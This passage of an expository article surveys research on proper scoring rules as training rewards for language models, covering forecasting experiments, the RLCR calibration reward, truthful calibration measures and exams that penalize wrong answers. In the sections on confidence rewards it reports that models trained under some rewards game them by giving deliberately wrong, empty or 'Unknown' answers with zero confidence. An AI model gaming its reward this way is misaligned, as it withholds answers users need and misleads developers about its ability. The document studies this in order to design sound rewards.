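Lower is better in both columns, so B wins on the Brier score and A wins on log loss. Under the Brier score, B's one bad forecast scores almost 1, the maximum, which is about the same as 16 of A's forecasts combined. Under log loss it scores 6.9, about the same as 24 of A's, and the penalty has no upper limit. Both rankings are valid. An investor who can absorb one bad surprise might hire B, while one who would be ruined by it should hire A.

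This disagreement doesn't change what a forecaster should report, but it can affect a language model in training, which learns by comparing imperfect reports. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested how much it matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to forecast news events. Each of the five training runs used the same data and settings but a different proper rule as the reward.

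### From a rule to a training signal

Each yes-or-no question was about an event due to be settled 7 to 90 days after the forecast date. One question, as of 3 December 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model also received summaries of news articles published before the forecast date. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing. The event happened in 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions.

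Two of the five rewards were the log score and the Brier score, the latter negated so that higher is better. The third was the *spherical* score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast. The other two came from the *beta family*, which lets a designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to probabilities near 0.5. When an event doesn't happen, the Beta(8,8) penalty for a forecast of 0.1 is only about 0.000003 larger than for a forecast of 0, while the largest possible penalty is 0.5. A model trained on this rule therefore gets almost no extra reward for distinguishing 10% chances from 1% chances.

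For each training question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training method, Dr. GRPO, scores every answer and subtracts the group's average score. It then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

Suppose a group has only three answers, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.25 and 0.7, and the event happens. The table shows each answer's score minus the group average:

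| Reward | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −2.03 | +0.50 | +1.53 |
| Brier | −0.42 | −0.02 | +0.45 |
| Spherical | −0.40 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.46 | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.17 | −0.15 | +0.32 |

The log and Beta(2,8) rewards make the answer 0.25 more likely, and the other three make it less likely. Under the log reward, 0.02 scores so badly that it pulls the group average well below the score for 0.25. Beta(8,8) gives 0.02 and 0.25 almost equally bad scores.

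All five rules are still proper. Training makes high answers more likely when an event happens and low answers more likely when it doesn't, and over enough questions these effects cancel out only if the model reports the true chances. But the researchers stopped training after 200 steps, so the five models could have different remaining errors.

### What the five models scored

The researchers sampled five answers to each test question and scored all 4,825. In the table, AUC is the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't happen, so it measures discrimination.

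| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | AUC | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **0.5132** | **0.0434** | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | **0.7511** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
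| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

For comparison, someone who gave every event a probability of 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204.

All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the original, four at the 1% level and the Beta(8,8)-trained model at the 5% level. The Brier-trained model improved by 0.0213, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0118 to 0.0314. These comparisons are only with the original, so they don't support a ranking of the trained models. The top two differ by 0.0005, about a fortieth of what either gained from training.

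The model trained on the Brier score did best on the Brier score, and the model trained on the log score did best on log loss. It would be natural to conclude that developers should train on whichever rule they will be tested on. But Turtel and colleagues also scored every model on all five rules, and did so in two further ways: with one answer per question, and with the median of the five answers. The next table shows where each model placed among the five on the rule used to train it:

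| Rule used for both training and testing | All answers | One answer | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Brier | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| Spherical | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| Beta(2,8) | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| Beta(8,8) | 5th | 5th | 5th |

The model trained on the Beta(8,8) rule came last every time when scored by that same rule. When the median of five answers was scored, the Brier-trained model came first under all five rules.

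The researchers then repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The log-trained models averaged better on log loss (0.513 against 0.524), and every one of them beat every Brier-trained model, though the closest pair differed by only 0.001. But the log-trained models also averaged better on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682 on that score, so changing the seed affected it more than changing the rule did. The Brier-trained model's lead on the Brier score in the main experiment could easily be luck.

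A developer should therefore choose a test that suits the forecasts' purpose, then find out which reward does best on it. If confident mistakes would be disastrous, the test should be log loss, whichever rule the model was trained on. Reporting more than one proper score, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, also helps, because if two models each score best on the rule used to train them, comparing them on only one of those rules may partly measure how well the training matched the test.

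### Similar scores from different errors

The researchers also divided each model's improvement into three parts. *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Information* is how closely the forecasts follow what actually happens, and *noise* is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. The figures are percentages of the original model's Brier score, and a positive number means that the change helped:

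| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from reducing bias. The original model probably overestimated how likely events were, since all the trained models made more low forecasts than it did.

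The log-trained and Brier-trained models improved by almost the same amount overall, but the Brier-trained model gained more information and the log-trained model became less noisy. This difference persisted when the researchers repeated the training. Their analysis gave a probability above 99.9% that the Brier-trained models had more information, and a similar probability that the log-trained models had less noise. These probabilities depend on a statistical model of how forecasts vary and on only three training runs with each rule, but they are much stronger evidence than the tiny differences in overall scores.

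Averaging several answers removes noise but can't add information. In the main experiment, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. A user who can collect five answers per question might therefore prefer the Brier-trained model, while one who will act on a single answer might prefer the steadier log-trained model.

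It isn't clear that the shape of the rule caused the difference. The two models that gained the most information also wrote the longest answers, and the model trained on Beta(8,8) wrote answers about seven times as long as those of the model trained on the spherical rule. The models may have extracted more from the articles by reasoning for longer. The researchers count the unequal lengths as a limitation, because the models trained for the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation. They also tested only one base model and one set of questions, trained three of the five versions only once, and didn't tune the settings separately for each reward.

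### Rules that reward effort

The model received its news summaries, but a person paid for forecasts usually has to find the evidence herself. Proper rules differ in how much they pay her for doing so. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study this with a coin whose chance of heads, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert must forecast tomorrow's flip. Today she can flip the coin as often as she likes at a cost of c per flip. After seeing k heads in n flips, she should believe that the chance of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

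She would report that belief honestly under any proper rule, even if she had never flipped the coin and said 0.5. The rule affects when she stops flipping. Doubling every payment would make her flip more under any rule, so the researchers put all the rules on the same scale. On that scale, an expert who never flips expects a score of 0, and one who knows p exactly expects an average of 1.

After n flips, another flip raises her expected score by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/2n². Here G″ measures how sharply the rule's bowl-shaped curve of honest expected scores bends at p. She stops when this gain falls below c, after roughly

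**n = √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/2c)**

On this common scale, G″ is 24 everywhere for the Brier score and about 5.18/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. If each flip costs 0.0001, the results for a fair coin and a very unfair one are:

| Chance of heads | Flips under log | Typical error | Flips under Brier | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 | 0.039 | 173 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 161 | 0.017 | 75 | 0.025 |

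With the log score, the number of flips worth making is the same whatever the coin's bias. With the Brier score, it is slightly higher than with the log score when the coin is fair, but less than half as high when heads is rare.

Neyman and colleagues prove that, when flips are cheap, an index calculated from G″ determines the expert's expected error. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), lists the values for common rules. An expert paid by the Brier score has about 7% more absolute error and 10% more squared error than one paid by the log score. The Brier score measures squared error, so an organiser who wants forecasts with better Brier scores should pay by the log score instead. A third rule minimizes squared error, but it improves on the log score by only about 2%.

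The ranking changes if the organiser cares mainly about avoiding large errors. If she raises the error to the 16th power instead of squaring it, so that large errors count for nearly everything, the Brier score is almost the best possible rule, and for still higher powers the spherical score is. Under the log score, more of the budget goes to precision near 0 and 1, where errors are small anyway.

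In the language model experiment, the log-trained models also had slightly better Brier scores on average across the repeated runs. This result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because the difference was tiny and the models couldn't gather more evidence.

### When people see the payments

The theory assumes that the expert calculates her expected score perfectly. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether students at the University of Pittsburgh respond to a proper rule as the theory predicts. The experiment used the *binarized scoring rule*, which pays a fixed prize with a probability that depends on the Brier score. Like the lottery that Zhang and colleagues proposed for peer grading, this rule keeps honesty the best strategy even for people who dislike risk.

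A computer chose a red or a blue urn at random. Participants were told the chance that it would choose red, such as 80%, and then had to report the chance of red. If a participant reported q, her chance of winning $8 was 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance when red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
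| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The researchers knew the right answer, so they could count every other report as false. All participants were told that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning. What varied was how much else they learned about the payments. Each version had 59 or 60 participants, who made ten of these reports:

| What participants learned about the payments | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
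|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the payment method, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives for honesty nearly doubled the rate of false reports. When participants could see their exact chances of winning, those who reported falsely also tended to shift their reports towards 50%. In another version, participants saw their chances of winning only after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

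The payment table may explain the false reports. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn comes up. One participant explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Risk aversion didn't predict who misreported. With the calculator, reports no longer shifted towards 50%, which suggests that some participants had trouble combining the two chances. But false reports were still more common than when people saw no figures.

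In a separate test, 162 people chose from a list of these pairs of chances without being asked for a belief, and most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. An ordinary Brier payment had a similar problem. When the chance wasn't 50%, 39.2% of reports were false with the payment figures shown and 25.6% without them.

Misreports like these can change the result of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. When participants didn't see the payment figures, men estimated their chance of winning at 15 percentage points higher than women who performed similarly did. When they saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The same proper scoring rule was used in both cases, but displaying the figures hid a difference in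 confidence that the experiment was meant to measure.

The same three researchers later reviewed other methods in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs also discourage honest reports. Organisers can still use proper rules, but they should test how people respond to the payments before relying on the reports.

### Finding evidence and reporting it

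A language model doesn't need to understand its reward for training to work. The prompt that Turtel and colleagues used asked for a well-calibrated forecast and didn't mention a scoring formula. But a model that has to find its own evidence can lose points in two places, and its score doesn't show which. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, separate them:

- The **information gap** is the loss from missing relevant evidence. It compares the best forecast from everything published by that date with the best forecast from what the model actually found.
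- The **reporting gap** is the loss from using that evidence badly. It compares the best forecast from what the model found with the probability it reported.

Suppose the articles a model has read support a probability of 0.7, but it reports 0.6. On half of such questions, the articles it missed would raise the best forecast to 0.9, and on the other half they would lower it to 0.5. Under the Brier score, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, is how much higher the model's average loss is than that of a forecaster who had read everything. Ye and colleagues prove that the two gaps add up to this difference under any strictly proper rule, as long as the model has no access to information from after the forecast date.

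A model that sincerely misjudges its evidence also has a reporting gap, so the gap doesn't measure honesty. In the five-rule experiment, all the models read the same summaries, so in these terms they differed only in their reporting gaps. In that study, "information" meant how well a model used the evidence it was given.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. The training set had 1,028 events from Polymarket, and the reward was the Brier score plus small penalties for badly formatted answers. On new events from March to May 2026, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those above. To find out which gap had shrunk, the researchers had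 models forecast from evidence other models had collected, and found that both searching and reporting had improved.

They also found that a common training step can remove a proper rule's incentive for honest reports. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score, as Dr. GRPO does, but then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This causes a problem because the standard deviation depends on the outcome, whereas dividing by a fixed number would be harmless.

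Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model's answers are all close to 0.2. Their Brier scores vary about four times as much if the event happens as they do if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the training signal about four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. By the formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, training then pushes the model towards a report of about 0.06 instead of 0.2. Once its answers are near 0.06, the target falls to about 0.015. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious.

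In their experiments, including this step made the models' probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome they rated most likely was correct. A developer who tested only for correct answers would have missed the change in the probabilities.

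## Rewarding a model for its answer and its stated confidence

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change whether it rains, a language model that states how likely its answer is to be right can affect the outcome it is predicting, because it can always give a wrong answer. Developers want models to state their confidence so that users know which answers to check, and a proper scoring rule looks like the obvious way to train them to do this.

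Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right. The model's reward is the negative of the Brier score, −(q − x)², where q is its stated confidence and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gives its best answer and reports 0.6, its expected reward is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a string of nonsense, and reports 0, its reward is 0, the highest possible.

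The report of 0 is honest, since the answer has no chance of being right. The Brier score is still proper, because honest confidence earns the highest expected reward for any given answer. But propriety doesn't determine which answer the model should give. With honest confidence, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This is highest for answers that are sure to be right or sure to be wrong, and answers that are sure to be wrong are much easier to find.

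Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on this reward alone. The model's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 63% to 0%, and it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both a perfect 0.00, so a developer who checked only those two would have thought the training had worked.

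### Adding a point for a correct answer

Damani and colleagues fix this by adding 1 to the reward when the answer is right. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", and its reward is

**x − (q − x)²**

The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as before, so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²
= p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the model reports q = p, so honest reporting is still best. The remaining term, p², rises with the chance of being right, so the model should also give its best answer. In the example, the best answer has an expected reward of 0.36, an alternative with a 30% chance has 0.09, and deliberate nonsense has 0.

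The fix depends on how heavily the Brier score counts. Doubling its weight changes the expected reward for an honest report to p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.08, so a nonsense answer would score better. With a weight of k, deliberate errors have a higher expected reward than honest attempts when p is below 1 − 1/k, so any weight up to 1 is safe.

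Replacing the Brier score with the log score also brings the problem back. A model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, and it would do better by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. A larger bonus for correct answers would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the log penalty for a right answer given with very low confidence is unbounded. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus removes the problem for any bounded proper scoring rule.

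Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give more general conditions. They let the reward be any smooth function f(c) for a right answer with stated confidence c, and any smooth function g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that a model can't gain by misreporting its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose exactly when three conditions hold:

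- At every confidence c, the slopes of the two functions satisfy c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0.
- As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
- As confidence approaches 0, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make the reward proper, and the third prevents deliberate errors. An honest model's expected reward is c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c). By the first condition, its slope is f(c) − g(c), so a better chance of being right raises the expected reward as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones. The gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so checking it there is enough.

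The double-weighted Brier reward fails this check. At a stated confidence of 0.1, it gives −0.62 for a right answer and −0.02 for a wrong one. At the same confidence, RLCR gives 0.19 and −0.01.

An ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also meets the three conditions, but only because it ignores confidence, so the model neither gains nor loses by misstating it. For an honest report to be the single best one, the reward for a right answer must strictly rise with stated confidence and the reward for a wrong one must strictly fall.

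### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in the answer. The researchers used a form of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation, the step that Ye and colleagues found to distort probabilities.

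The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and average results on six other datasets. The AUC here is the probability that a right answer received a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
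| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model that was rewarded only for right answers claimed to be almost certain of nearly everything. RLCR corrected this with little or no loss of accuracy, since the difference of 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. On the other datasets, the RLCR model's confidence was still typically about 20 points away from its accuracy.

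Most of the improvement came from the reward. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip its written analysis. The model rewarded only for right answers still had an ECE of 0.34 when they asked it to write one.

RLCR had less of an advantage in mathematics. Its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for rewarding only right answers, and it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But using a second model to estimate confidence also gave an ECE of 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUC of 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67.

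The researchers also tried keeping the plain Brier reward but applying it only to the part of the output where the model analysed and stated its confidence, so that the reward no longer encouraged wrong answers. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but the AUC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but not much about which of its answers were right.

RLCR reduced accuracy more in later tests by another team. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same Qwen model on mathematics and got an average accuracy of 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with a reward for right answers only. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. RLCR still improved the Qwen model's calibration, reducing its ECE from 0.40 to 0.22. The theorem shows that the best possible model under RLCR loses no accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will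 find that model.

In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also states a second confidence within its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if its two confidences differ. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for having stated a high confidence within its reasoning. This method raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 56.5% and reduced its ECE to 0.18.

The extra penalties make the reward improper, because a model can reduce them by understating both confidences. If each penalty has a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating a confidence of about 0.48 in its answer. This may help in training, since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. But the same formula would be a poor evaluation metric, because it would score an honest model worse than one that understated its confidence.

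*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to lists of answers. The model earns a point for each correct answer and loses the average squared error of its confidences. On a medical dataset where the model named three diagnoses, its lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by an ordinary RLCR model. However, its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the ordinary model.

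### Deliberate errors in practice

Damani and colleagues first looked for deliberate errors in a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The instructions allowed it to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 if it was very unsure. With RLCR, the model was right 34.4% of the time. When the log score replaced the Brier score, it gave an invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0%.

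They found no sign of deliberate errors when they trained a model on HotpotQA with the log version. Its accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%. But they tested it on questions with all the evidence present. Deliberate errors should be most common on questions with missing evidence, because they increase the reward when a model would probably have been wrong anyway.

Tan and colleagues separated questions by difficulty and did find deliberate errors. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets: the original HotpotQA, a version with some paragraphs removed, and two collections of mathematics problems called BigMath and DeepMath-103K. The table shows accuracy under five of their rewards:

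| Reward | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard | Original HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 31.2% | 65.0% |
| Right answers, with double-weighted Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 65.1% |
| Right answers, with log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
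| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by about 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, compared with rewarding only correct answers. The model had learned to give up mainly where it was likely to fail. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

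A user might well prefer "Unknown" to a wrong guess, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge they haven't settled when a model should decline to answer. But these rewards also led the model to stop answering questions it could have answered. On DeepMath, even its accuracy on easy problems fell from 53% to zero.

The theory correctly predicts that the log version would do more damage, because it makes deliberate errors worthwhile when the model's chance of being right is below 65%, compared with 50% for the double-weighted Brier score. It doesn't explain why doubling the Brier weight destroyed accuracy on DeepMath but made almost no difference on hard BigMath problems, where the model was usually wrong. Tan and colleagues leave this question open, but one possible reason is that training can reinforce a wrong answer with zero confidence only if the model produces one.

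They also tested the log score with a weight of about 0.19. In theory, deliberate errors can then increase the reward only when the model's confidence is close to zero, and the researchers saw no sign of such errors. A small loophole may therefore be harmless in practice. The researchers warn that larger loopholes can be hard to notice, because a model's overall accuracy may rise during training even as it gives up on some questions.

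Even rewards that meet all three conditions can produce different errors, as with the five rules for forecasting. Some penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained on rewards that penalized overconfidence less ended up more overconfident.

### Three models with the same score

A developer might also use the RLCR reward to grade finished models, since it combines accuracy and honesty in one number. The average reward is simply accuracy minus the Brier score. Here are three invented models:

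| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | Always 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Selective | 36% | 1 when right, 0 when wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Overconfident | 68% | Always 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

The models get the same grade but suit different users. A hospital that can pass difficult cases to a doctor should choose the selective model, which would handle 36% of cases without a mistake and flag the rest. Someone who must act on every answer and can't check any should choose the overconfident model, because it is right most often. The steady model's stated confidence accurately reflects how often it is wrong, but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

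For a perfectly calibrated model, the average reward equals the square of its accuracy plus the variance of its stated confidence. The steady model gets 0.36 + 0, and the selective model gets 0.13 + 0.23. A model can therefore make up for lower accuracy with stated confidence that better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This is reasonable in training, where both improvements are welcome, but the average reward alone doesn't show which one a model has made.

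The Brier score alone is even less suitable for comparing these models. Each language model predicts whether its own answers are right, so two models taking the same exam are forecasting different events, unlike two weather forecasters predicting the same rain. A model that is right 12% of the time and always says 0.12 gets a Brier score of 0.11, much better than the steady model's 0.24.

ECE can mislead too. Damani and colleagues' model rewarded only for right answers stated a confidence of 85–100% on every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a fairly easy test, it was right 91% of the time, so its ECE was only 0.09, compared with 0.30 for RLCR. But its AUC was 0.50, which means its confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while RLCR's AUC was 0.73. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model rewarded only for right answers had an accuracy of 12% and an ECE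 of 0.88.

Developers should therefore report accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately, because a good figure for one can hide a bad figure for another.

### Calibration measures that can't be gamed

ECE is also a poor incentive. With one question, it is the absolute gap between report and outcome, which isn't a proper scoring rule. With more questions, a forecaster can use a dishonest new report to offset an old error. Suppose she has said 0.7 on ten days and it rained on six of them. The next evening she is certain of rain. If she says 1, her ECE over the eleven days will be 0.091. If she says 0.7, it will have rained on seven of the eleven days in that group, and her ECE will be 0.064.

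Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues showed in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) that existing measures can give a dishonest forecaster a far better score than an honest one. They proposed a measure that checks calibration on a random subset of the forecasts, and proved that an honest forecaster's score on it is within a constant factor of the best possible. In 2025, Qiao and Zhao designed another approximately truthful measure, which also limits the losses of people who act on the forecasts.

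Later in 2025, Hartline, Hu and Wu published *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. The measure applies when a forecaster makes all her reports before seeing any outcomes, as a model does in an exam. It splits the reports into two groups, those above a threshold and those below it. It adds up the errors (q − x) in each group, then adds the squares of the two totals. Finally, it averages this sum over all possible thresholds.

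Squaring the totals removes the incentive to misreport. If the outcomes are independent, luck adds an expected total of p(1 − p) summed over all the questions, however the reports are grouped. The forecaster can reduce only her systematic error, and honest reports bring that to zero.

Like ECE, such a measure still gives forecasters no reason to learn more. The forecaster who ignores the barometer and the calibrated one who reads it both have zero systematic error, so they have the same expected score.

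### Exams that penalize wrong answers

Most tests of language models don't require a model to state its confidence. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this scoring teaches models to guess. Their article develops an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

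"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the first cause of false answers to pretraining, where a model learns to predict text under log loss. If the model can't learn a person's birthday from the training data, its best prediction spreads probability over many dates. That prediction honestly expresses ignorance, but when the model generates text, it picks one date and states it as fact. The paper proves, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

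Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but its test scores would then fall. OpenAI's article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

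The proposed solution is to penalize wrong answers. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost

**t/(1 − t)** points,

while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right expects p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

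Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, because the right threshold depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about how many people an elevator can carry could be dangerous. A model that knows the penalty can also guess when wrong answers aren't penalized. When the instructions stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy on the ordinary test was partly due to its reluctance to guess.

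The three invented models show how much the penalty matters. Suppose each answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Overconfident | 0.68 | 0.36 | −0.28 | −2.20 |

A single exam records only whether the model's confidence was above one threshold. Using several penalties reveals differences that the RLCR reward did not show.

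The two approaches are closely related. Kalai and colleagues also describe an equivalent exam in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t. If an examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1 for each question, a model's average score is half its RLCR reward, plus one half. All three models in the table would therefore average 0.68. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted mixture of exams with different penalties, plus fixed payments for right and wrong answers.

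Other researchers have used this idea in training. Lee and Lee tested one such method, behavioral calibration. In mathematics, it had an accuracy of 54.8% and an ECE of 0.23, almost the same as RLCR's results.

Some benchmarks now penalize errors as well. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this scoring an improvement on plain accuracy, but point out that its 50% threshold won't suit every use.

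The researchers tested their proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. On the standard test, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer maximizing accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions explained how answers would be scored, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for errors, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less informative because declining made no sense there, so the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead.

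Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the instructions stated how the exam was scored. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty makes the test fairer, but to score well a model also needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right.

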